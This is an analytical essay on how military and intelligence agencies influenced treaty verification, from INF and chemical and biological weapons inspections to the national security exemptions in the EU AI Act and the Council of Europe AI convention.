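The talks in Geneva concerned intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In March 1987 the United States proposed letting each side visit any suspect site on the other's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal. An administration official acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that Soviet inspectors could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters. The official expected the Soviets to hold back because the United States could respond by demanding to see KGB headquarters.

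In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification regime that went beyond what the Americans were prepared for, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). By August American officials were arguing among themselves. One plan would have allowed inspections at two hours' notice and stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987), Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told defence journalists that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the plan and that parts of them wanted "some exemptions". Some allies also had doubts.

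In the last week of August, American negotiators cut the proposed challenge inspections back to a few facilities. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO governments had resisted the original plan because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about how Soviet inspections would affect American facilities. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

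These agencies had good reason to worry. A missile plant may hold designs unrelated to the treaty, and an inspector who can choose any building can choose one for its secrets. The American government itself planned for its inspectors under the final treaty to collect military and industrial intelligence as well as check on missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*. The FBI would have had to watch hundreds of Soviet visitors. The European allies were in a stronger position than any American agency, because many of the missiles were on their territory and inspectors could not enter without their consent.

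The administration explained the retreat differently. Earlier plans had let each side keep 100 of these missiles, but in July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate them everywhere. The White House said that this total ban would leave no working factories or launch sites to inspect. The argument has some merit. A total ban is easier to monitor than a numerical limit, because any missile sighted is a violation. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, used the same reasoning when he said that a treaty limiting long-range missiles would need more inspection.

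But a week after the treaty was signed, Nitze conceded in a speech, preserved with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. He said that only inspections at any time and place, without refusal, offered hope of a guarantee against that, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was "not in our own interests". So the global ban made it easier to give up the original proposal, but it was not the whole reason.

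The agencies clearly helped to narrow the proposal, but it is much less clear that they made the president accept terms he opposed. Reagan had long demanded strict verification, but he also wanted a treaty before he left office, and the narrower terms removed an obstacle to one. He could overrule the Pentagon, and did so when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. A president who had examined the March proposal closely might have withdrawn it without pressure from the CIA. Time also reported that some hard-liners had seen the strict terms as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement, so the March proposal is weak evidence that Washington ever wanted inspections of that kind.

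### What the missile treaty allowed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors could visit sites that the two governments had listed. From July 1988, American teams of ten had 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. The host side escorted every team.

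Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant for as long as thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets to a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk mattered because, according to Carlucci, there was evidence that it also made a long-range missile the treaty did not ban. After the first visits, each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

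These measures would not have found a missile hidden at an unlisted site. Nitze replied that verification had to detect militarily significant cheating early enough for the United States to respond, and that a few hidden missiles would not be militarily significant. The Soviet Union could not test them, train crews on them or maintain their bases without being noticed. Nitze's standard resembles the "imperfect" one that Christian Herter had defended in the test-ban talks, and conservatives disliked both for the same reason.

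Some of them worked in the Pentagon. A February 1988 newspaper article in the same CIA file describes a dispute over how many SS-20s existed. The Soviets had declared 650, and some officials thought they were hiding a substantial force. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Carlucci, by then defence secretary, asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. If that is accurate, a political leader was pressing an intelligence agency to change a judgement that could have led the Senate to reject the treaty. In 1959 an intelligence estimate had damaged the test-ban talks, partly because outsiders could not check it.

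The agencies that disliked the inspections also gained a large role in running them. Reagan placed the new On-Site Inspection Agency inside the Defense Department, where a committee that included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supervised it. The FBI director chose the inspection agency's deputy for counterintelligence. Harahan gives early estimates of up to 400 staff and an annual budget of more than $120 million. The arrangement was reasonable because the military knew the sites and had to escort the visiting inspectors. It also gave the people with secrets a way to protect them without blocking the treaty.

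### How Gorbachev brought the General Staff to accept inspectors

Soviet officers had kept military facts even from the diplomats who were negotiating about them. At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the head of the Soviet delegation was Vladimir Semenov, who had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade. According to *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974), he confused the sizes of the American Minuteman missile and the much larger Soviet SS-9. General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him, and afterwards asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because such things "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

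Little had changed by the Carter years. In a conference transcript held by the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant recalls that nobody taught the Foreign Ministry about military matters, though an officer might help a friend and add, "Please don't tell anyone that I told you". A diplomat in that position could not judge whether an inspection would do harm. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, finds that the Russian military's influence on arms control still depends partly on how far it can monopolise the relevant information.

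Gorbachev attacked this monopoly soon after he took power in 1985. According to the CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), he listened to civilian scientists, authorised an arms control department in the Foreign Ministry and expanded the international department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, among other measures. The international department then recruited General Viktor Starodubov, a respected specialist on verification, from the General Staff. The party leadership now had someone who could tell it whether the military's objections were technically sound.

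The first big test was a 35-state conference in Stockholm on military exercises. The Soviet Union had refused to let foreigners inspect exercises on its territory. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator at the conference together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Gorbachev announced bold initiatives in January 1986, but at first his diplomats changed little in what they did, and the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff then fought over the negotiating position. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl accident that April was decisive.

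At the end of August the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm and announced that the Soviet Union was ready to accept on-site inspection. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* that he spoke to the delegates in civilian clothes and then put on his uniform for the press. Because its own chief had announced the concession, the General Staff could hardly blame it on naive diplomats.

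The concession was small. Teams of four officers could visit large exercises, and the host country could not refuse, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors carried out five inspections in 1987. Soviet officers disliked the idea, and military establishments in several other countries strongly resisted it, according to Lundin. Still, the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of forces deep inside its territory for the first time, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

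Gorbachev strengthened his hold on the military in May 1987, after a West German teenager landed a small aircraft beside the Kremlin. He replaced the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, with Dmitri Yazov, the most junior of the fourteen deputy ministers. CIA analysts considered Yazov completely dependent on Gorbachev and thought few senior officers would now dare to resist.

Gorbachev imposed losses on the Soviet military, but it also had reasons to support arms control. The CIA's analysts, who admitted that much of their evidence was second-hand, thought his proposals broadly suited a military that was turning its attention to high-technology conventional weapons. The National Security Archive says the military supported the INF treaty because it removed American missiles with very short flight times to Soviet targets. However, officers heavily criticised Gorbachev for giving up 239 modern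 Oka missiles, which the Soviets said fell outside the treaty's limits because their range was only 400 kilometres. Coe and Vaynman describe how Soviet leaders came to conclude that their officers were largely hiding waste. Having experts of their own probably helped the leaders reach that conclusion.

### Chemical weapons and the retreat from "anywhere, any time"

The United States had already made a similar offer on chemical weapons. In Geneva on 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty to ban them. Its provisions on challenge inspections, in which one member could demand to visit a suspect site in another, referred to unimpeded access to any place the host government controlled. The phrase associated with this position was "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", which an article published by the U.S. Army calls ominous. According to a study from the Friedrich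 Ebert Foundation, the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even a routine inspection of each other's sites in 1984. Many observers suspected that some of the draft's supporters in Washington were counting on the Soviet Union to refuse.

In August 1987, while American officials were backing away from strict inspection of missile plants, Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspection of chemical weapons sites. By December, Nitze was welcoming Soviet agreement in principle to mandatory challenge inspections, but he also said that protecting unrelated secrets needed further talks. As late as 1990, President George Bush's administration still had no detailed position on how such inspections would work, and talks on that part of the treaty stalled.

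On 15 July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a more limited form of challenge inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which is hostile to the treaty, describes this as a concession that sped up the negotiations. The 1991 Gulf War had also made Bush keener to finish the treaty. The National Defense University's *U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* says the threat that Iraq would use chemical weapons against American troops made a treaty seem more urgent.

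Pentagon and intelligence officials had reasons to want the narrower version, but the evidence that they forced it on Bush is thinner than for the missile talks. Inspections were also riskier than under the INF treaty, which let only one rival send inspectors, because any member of a worldwide convention could ask to visit a laboratory that designed stealth aircraft or nuclear warheads. American lawyers worried about private property too, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches without a warrant. Bush would have had to deal with both problems even without pressure from the Pentagon.

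From the late 1980s British officials held practice challenge inspections at their own military sites, including some very sensitive ones, to measure the risk that inspections would expose secrets. One team played the inspectors and looked for evidence of a violation, while the site's staff tried to show there was none without revealing anything else. Britain reported to the negotiators in Geneva that inspectors could get useful access even to highly secret places if the staff prepared properly.

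These trials were valuable because they tested a claim that agencies could usually make unchallenged. The Ministry of Defence could point to the room or document that had caused trouble, and the Foreign Office could ask whether covering it would solve the problem. The trials could not prove that managed access would catch a clever cheat, because the mock inspectors were British and the sites presumably had no chemical weapons to hide.

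### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites them among the precedents for overseeing advanced AI. A member that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected state's territory. The OPCW's 41-member governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Many treaties instead require a vote to approve an inspection.

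The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches an airport or other point of entry. It may then propose a wider perimeter around the site than the one the accuser drew, which keeps the team further back at first. The host has 36 hours after the team's arrival to bring it to the wider perimeter, and the two sides may negotiate for another 72 hours over the final perimeter. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival, which is five days after the initial notice if the host got the minimum 12 hours.

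In that time the host could move a lot of equipment, so from 12 hours after the team's arrival it must record every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors can check those records and, once they reach the perimeter, watch the exits, search departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples along the boundary. These precautions work better against equipment moved by lorry than against flasks carried out in a pocket, because inspectors may not search people who leave.

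Inside the site, the host negotiates how much access the inspectors get, under rules that let it protect unrelated secrets. Staff may remove papers from desks, switch off computers and cover sensitive equipment. They may also ask the inspectors to set their instruments to show only whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. This last restriction is particularly good because it removes unneeded information while keeping nearly all that the inspectors need.

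A host that will not open every building may ask the inspectors to pick some at random. If a site has 40 similar buildings and the inspectors choose 10, they have a 25% chance of entering the only one that holds evidence. If three buildings hold evidence, they have about a 59% chance of entering at least one. The host doesn't know which buildings they will choose, so it cannot safely leave a violation in any of them. The same method works for rooms within a building or crates within a store.

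A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object doesn't violate the treaty. It might lift one corner of a shroud, let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, or provide records. For example, engineers could show that a secret radar under a cover has no pipes or tanks. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, and the inspectors then report what they found and how far the host cooperated. Too many refusals will look suspicious, although they don't prove a violation.

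The British approach considerably eased the trade-off between transparency and security for chemical weapons, because inspectors look for particular substances and production equipment. It helps less when a forbidden activity looks like the secret one being protected.

### The American exemptions and the unused inspection

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry it out, with two exemptions that weakened inspection in the United States. The president may refuse a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests. The law also forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad.

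The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a US president who used the power to refuse one would be violating the convention. The rule against sending samples abroad is less drastic, since American laboratories could analyse them, but a government that had accused the United States would have to trust results produced there. Both provisions set a precedent for other members.

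The exemption may not have come from the Pentagon. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had publicly supported ratification, and the strongest opposition came from conservative senators, including Jesse Helms, who also helped to defeat the test ban two years later. Whoever wanted the exemption, it gave defence and intelligence agencies a new way to block inspections. Instead of persuading a negotiator to narrow the treaty, an agency could wait for an inspection request and then ask the president to refuse it.

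No president has had to decide, because no member requested a challenge inspection for more than 25 years after the convention took effect. The OPCW carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared sites in the same period. Governments did accuse each other of breaking the convention, the United States repeatedly, but they used private questions, public statements or other investigations instead of challenge inspections.

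Managed access may partly explain the lack of requests for challenge inspections. If a host can take five days and shroud equipment, an accuser may doubt that inspectors will find anything, and an inspection that finds nothing will help a guilty state look innocent. The accused may also respond by demanding a visit to one of the accuser's own secret sites. The accuser's intelligence agencies have some say too, because a government that wants inspectors to go to the right building may have to reveal how it knows about that building. None of these explanations requires a secret veto, and without any requests it is impossible to tell how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat.

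### Biopreparat and the people who knew

The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but, from the mid-1970s, built a huge weapons programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 civilians in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

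The Soviet Union carefully divided knowledge of its biological weapons programme. Members of the Politburo and Central Committee, together with the General Staff, made the main decisions, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about these decisions, according to a paper published by the National Defense University. According to the University of Maryland (2013), a small directorate of the General Staff ran the military part of the programme, and the government's Military Industrial Commission oversaw development and production.

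In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The events that followed in Moscow are unusually well documented because a Central Committee official kept the papers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents them in translation.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution under which the Soviet Union would say that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and might exchange some information with the United States. Yazov objected on 10 January, writing that there had been no accident at the military site and that an exchange would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had biological weapons. A day later a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and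 the passage was removed. Two Central Committee staff members complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose the information.

This is an unusually clear example of an informal veto. The Defence Ministry was able to comment on another ministry's draft, objected, and got the text removed within a day. Gorbachev had promoted the defence minister, Yazov, over more senior officers, and the CIA had expected him to be pliable. Choosing a loyal minister was evidently not enough to end the secrecy around this programme.

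The documents are less clear about whether Yazov blocked anyone who really wanted to tell the truth. The Foreign Ministry had proposed a modest exchange that would not have admitted the treaty violation, and the whole government had a strong interest in hiding it. After the British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman says that Gorbachev's earlier role is uncertain, and concludes that officials lied to each other and to Gorbachev as well as to the world. But that August Shevardnadze, who had helped open Soviet territory to missile inspectors, followed prepared talking points and told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

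Gorbachev had persuaded the General Staff to accept inspectors at missile bases partly because he had found experts who could check its advice. Very few people could do that for biological weapons. He also had much more to lose by opening biological weapons sites, because those weapons were illegal, while the missiles had been legal until he agreed to destroy them.

British and American experts visited part of the complex in January 1991. They got no confession but left more suspicious than before. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The exchange broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological sites.

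### Why the United States rejected the biological protocol

In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol to add verification measures to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 the draft required members to declare biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, accept some visits to declared sites, and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not help to catch violators and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

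On 4 September the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and produced harmless bacteria there, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had created, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The government said all three were defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the convention, which bans devices for delivering germs in war and has no explicit exception for research.

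Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for the rejection in July. This is fairly strong evidence of agency influence, because the officials had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made the decision look worse. The projects had serious purposes, and publishing a finding that the vaccine failed against the new strain would have shown an attacker which strain to use. But secrecy also protected the agencies from the embarrassment or legal dispute that a visit could have caused.

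Drug companies had been lobbying against intrusive visits for years. They feared that an inspector could steal a valuable strain of microbe or learn how a firm ran its fermenters, and that even a routine visit might make customers wonder what the firm was doing. These commercial risks were real, but American chemical manufacturers had faced comparable ones and still supported the chemical convention after working with negotiators on its rules. The drug industry had its main success before July 2001, while American and other negotiators were reducing the number of visits and the inspectors' powers. Those reductions should have made the final text easier for companies to accept, but they also made it easier for the government to call the text useless.

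The technical objection is stronger than critics of the decision usually admit. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, use the same fermenter for vaccines and weapons, and clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. Anthrax occurs in nature, so a trace of it proves much less than a trace of nerve gas. Biopreparat was enormous, yet only a defector exposed its scale. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol offered and still needed four years to get the government to admit, in 1995, that it had made biological weapons.

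Supporters of the protocol could answer that it did not have to catch every cheat. False declarations would give investigators something to check, and the visits of 1991 had at least increased suspicion of Biopreparat. A government worried only about weak verification would presumably have asked for stronger inspections, but American negotiators had spent much of the previous six years resisting them, under both Clinton and George W. Bush.

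That record is consistent with pressure from agencies and industry, but also with a sober judgement by the whole government. Inspectors needed enough access to recognise a secret weapons programme, and that access might also have revealed details of American biodefence. The new administration disliked many multilateral agreements and might have rejected the protocol even if the CIA and the Pentagon had had nothing to hide. Secrecy probably made the decision easier and firmer, but the evidence does not show that the president would otherwise have accepted the protocol.

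In December 2001 the American delegation went further and proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Neither the drug companies' complaints nor the defects of one draft required that, since the talks could have continued on a different text. But for an agency with biodefence projects to protect, any later draft that gave inspectors more access would have been a bigger problem than the one the United States had just rejected.

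## National security exemptions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI convention

European Union (EU) governments kept defence and intelligence work outside the AI Act altogether. This avoided the argument governments had in the arms-control cases about how much an inspector could see at a secret site. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on those who sell or use "high-risk" systems, including many that police and border guards want. The European Commission wrote the first draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers and ambassadors represent the 27 national governments, then had to agree on a text.

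### From military purposes to national security

The Commission's draft of April 2021 exempted AI systems for military purposes but did not mention national security. Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise text that added an exemption for national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper in which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and other civil liberties groups objected to the change, prints the two versions side by side. The Council settled its position on 18 November 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Parliament accepted a similar exemption in the final negotiations.

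| Stage | What the exemption covered |
|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
| Slovenian compromise, late 2021 | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" |
| Council position, November 2022 | Marketing and use of AI for the military, defence or national security |
| Final Article 2(3), 2024 | Systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity |

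Adding national security to the exemption mattered most, because it brought in domestic intelligence services, whose work overlaps with that of the police. The 2021 drafts referred to how a system was developed or used, but the final text refers to how it is marketed or used, "with or without modification", so an agency can use an ordinary commercial product and still claim the exemption. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exemption to contractors, and to police forces when their purpose is national security. Another sentence exempts systems that are not sold in the EU but whose output an agency uses there.

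### What "exclusively" does

Because of the word "exclusively", a company cannot avoid the Act by finding one military customer. If it sells the same system for intelligence work and ordinary policing, it has to comply. But Article 2(3) applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is exempt, so the Act can cover a system for one user but not for another.

Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how the exemption should work. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them. According to the copies kept by artificialintelligenceact.eu and by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, a product sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for national security. If police use a system made for an intelligence service against ordinary crime, the Act applies, and they must make sure that the system complies. The word "exclusively" therefore restricts sellers much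 more than it restricts agencies. The recital's opening sentence omits the word, which makes the exemption sound broader than it is in the article.

Work that falls under the EU AI Act's national security exemption is free from the Act's outright bans and from a long list of duties. Outside the exemption, a company must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The company must also register the system in an EU database. Public bodies that use such systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and national regulators can demand documents. Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition in public places, and may use it only for listed purposes.

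Lawmakers had a milder way to protect secrets than a full exemption. Police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, which regulators can see. This resembles managed access, and in principle it could have covered intelligence services too. The services could reasonably have objected that a single database of 27 countries' surveillance tools would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and that most people with access to it would work for governments other than their own. But secrecy is a better reason for refusing to register systems than for exempting them from every requirement in the Act, including the requirement that a system be accurate.

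According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, an agreement in principle of 7 May 2026 moves the AI Act's main high-risk duties in law enforcement and border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives police more time to prepare. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

### France's campaign in the Council

Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from leaked minutes. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, analyses more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions. On 18 November 2022, the day the Council settled its position, France's representative told the committee that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". When the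 ambassadors met again, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. A source on Parliament's side told the journalists that the battle was "one of the toughest" and that their side lost it.

France could not have won the exemption alone. The Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France and its eight supporters represent a little over 40%. Together they could have blocked the whole Act if all of them had been willing to vote against it, but speaking in support of France at a meeting is a much smaller step. Parliament's negotiators were also short of time. Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, wanted a deal before the European elections, and an official who was present recalled that the talks reached the Act's prohibitions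 at six in the morning, after a night of negotiation.

The word "maintained" matters because Slovenia's compromise had contained a national security exemption for about a year when the French ambassador spoke. France was defending something that other governments had already put in the text. Maggiore and colleagues show convincingly that France fought hard to keep and widen the exemption, but their evidence that France was responsible for it in the first place is weaker.

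It is weaker still as evidence about agencies. The minutes give the French government's position, and the journalists do not attribute that position to any ministry. France's ambassador in Coreper speaks on instructions from the Secretariat-General for European Affairs, an office under the prime minister that first reconciles the ministries' views. If the interior or defence ministry had overruled a more cautious ministry, it would have done so before the ambassador spoke.

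France's other interventions suggest that several ministries shaped its position, and two of them have little to do with the armed forces. In a document of 24 November 2023, France asked to keep the option of searching for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. That sounds like a request from an interior ministry. Nine days earlier, the French delegation had warned that companies might move to places where fundamental rights "did not play a role", a concern one would expect from an economics ministry.

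The ministries' submissions to the prime minister's office, or successive drafts of the ambassador's instructions, would settle whether there was an informal veto. If a draft had accepted secret registration and the interior ministry had then removed it, that would be a veto nearly as clear as the one Dmitri Yazov exercised over the Soviet statement on Sverdlovsk. The minutes are equally consistent with the president and ministers having agreed from the start. France's political leaders were openly enthusiastic about the technology. The country authorised AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics, and its constitutional court approved the plan in May 2023.

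### Whose responsibility is national security?

The governments defend the exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which says that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act also states that public international law is a better framework for military systems, and the Slovenian presidency's earlier draft made the same point about lethal force.

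A practical argument underlies the legal one. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, which the EU passed under its power to regulate the single market. Applying it to intelligence services would give market regulators a say in how those services look for spies and terrorists, and give EU judges, nearly all of them from other countries, the final decision. Allies also share secrets with these services on the understanding that nobody else will see them. Even a government with no internal disagreements might refuse outside supervision on these grounds.

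The EU's Court of Justice has been less deferential on national security than governments would like. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned French rules that made telecoms companies retain customers' data, it held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam reads the court as confining the exception to activities that a state carries out entirely by itself. On this reading, EU law applies to any obligations the state imposes on private companies in a field that EU law covers.

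The court also defined national security as preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. A threat to national security has to be more serious and more specific than the permanent risk of crime and disorder, which belongs to public security. In April 2022, in a case about phone data from an Irish murder investigation, the court refused to let governments treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security. Vogiatzoglou told Maggiore and colleagues that governments have to justify any use of the exception and that courts must interpret it very restrictively.

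The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" looks like a direct response to the 2020 ruling. Governments had tried almost the same wording in a proposed electronic privacy law in 2021. Vogiatzoglou argues that the court's case law ranks above the AI Act, so judges might one day narrow the exemption.

That seems right about the meaning of "national security" but less certain about private companies. In 2020 a government was trying to escape an EU law that already covered the telecoms companies. In the AI Act, by contrast, the EU's own legislators chose not to cover certain activities, and they have no general duty to regulate everything they could. A judge could still hold that a police force had interpreted "national security" too broadly. EU data protection law also still applies where an agency's data come from a private company, so an AI system outside the Act may still be covered by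 another law.

### One system, two customers

If a company sells software that finds a given face in live camera footage to both a city police force and a domestic intelligence service, the EU AI Act requires the company to assess and register the product, because policing is not an exempt purpose. The police need authorisation before they search a crowd for a suspect, but the intelligence service can use the same software and cameras to follow a suspected foreign agent without any authorisation under the Act. The service still benefits from the testing done on the product. A regulator who reads the company's documents will learn how accurate the software is, but not where the service uses it or against whom.

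If the service wants a function that the Act bans, such as guessing people's religion from their faces, the company can build a separate version and sell it only to the service. The Act does not cover that version. In the Verfassungsblog article, Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both kinds of customer to need two versions and doubts that the extra one would be profitable. This probably overstates the difficulty, since a service that finds the ordinary product adequate can buy it and use it as it likes.

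The hard case is when the police borrow the service's version. Using it to look for burglars would be illegal. If they use it at a demonstration and give national security as the reason, they can claim the exemption, because it does not depend on who they are. Under the court's definition, a planned bombing would justify the claim, but the prospect of broken windows would not. However, the police hold the evidence of what they expected, and they may tell a regulator who asks for it that the Act does not apply. A judge could examine the claim only if someone first learned of the surveillance and sued. The agency's control of information protects it here much as it protected the arms-control agencies that told their leaders what an inspector would find.

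ECNL had warned of this in its paper on the draft, arguing that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national security tool, but police forces allegedly also used and abused it. The groups proposed requiring any national security exemption to be strictly necessary and proportionate.

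Lawyers disagree about how much harm the exemption will do. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it does not make anything legal, because national constitutions and other laws still apply. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied, in effect, that those laws mostly help after a violation. Ekker is right about what agencies may do, but constitutional rights are a poor substitute for registration and prior approval, which are meant to let outsiders find out what agencies are doing.

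### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention that requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention deals with national security and defence in separate clauses, which have different origins.

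Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention allows a state to leave out activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A state may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. This follows the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has always kept defence out of the organisation's work, so defence ministries had little need to ask for the exclusion. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that the statute also gives the organisation authority over human rights, which still apply in military matters. They point out that the European Convention on Human Rights has an article on what states may suspend in wartime,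 which would be unnecessary if the rights did not apply then.

The national security clause and the treatment of private companies were the two most contentious issues in the Council of Europe talks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the dispute over the clause from anonymous interviews with people involved. The Commission, negotiating for the EU, pressed for the exemption, and the United States opposed it. American officials argued that a treaty covering national security would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted real obligations, and that states which respect human rights should not excuse themselves on security grounds. They gave way when it became clear that the Europeans could not change their position.

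The Commission had not proposed a national security exemption in its draft of the AI Act. But it needed a mandate from the member states to negotiate the convention, and the one they gave it in November 2022 did not allow it to include national security. That same month, these governments were settling the exemption in the AI Act. The Commission's position was close to Putnam's picture of a negotiator whose constituents have ruled out an outcome before the bargaining starts. Here the constituents were 27 governments, and their agencies' part in the decision is no easier to see than it was in Coreper.

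The American position is surprising for a country with such large intelligence agencies and whose domestic AI rules treat national security systems separately. If those agencies had a reliable veto over international commitments on AI, they would presumably have used it on this one. They may not have cared much, because the convention consists mostly of general principles and provides for periodic meetings of its members but no inspectors. American negotiators may also have expected Europe to refuse, in which case they risked nothing by making the proposal. Some hard-liners in Washington had supported strict missile inspections in 1987 for a similar reason. Hoxtell's interviews do not establish which explanation is correct.

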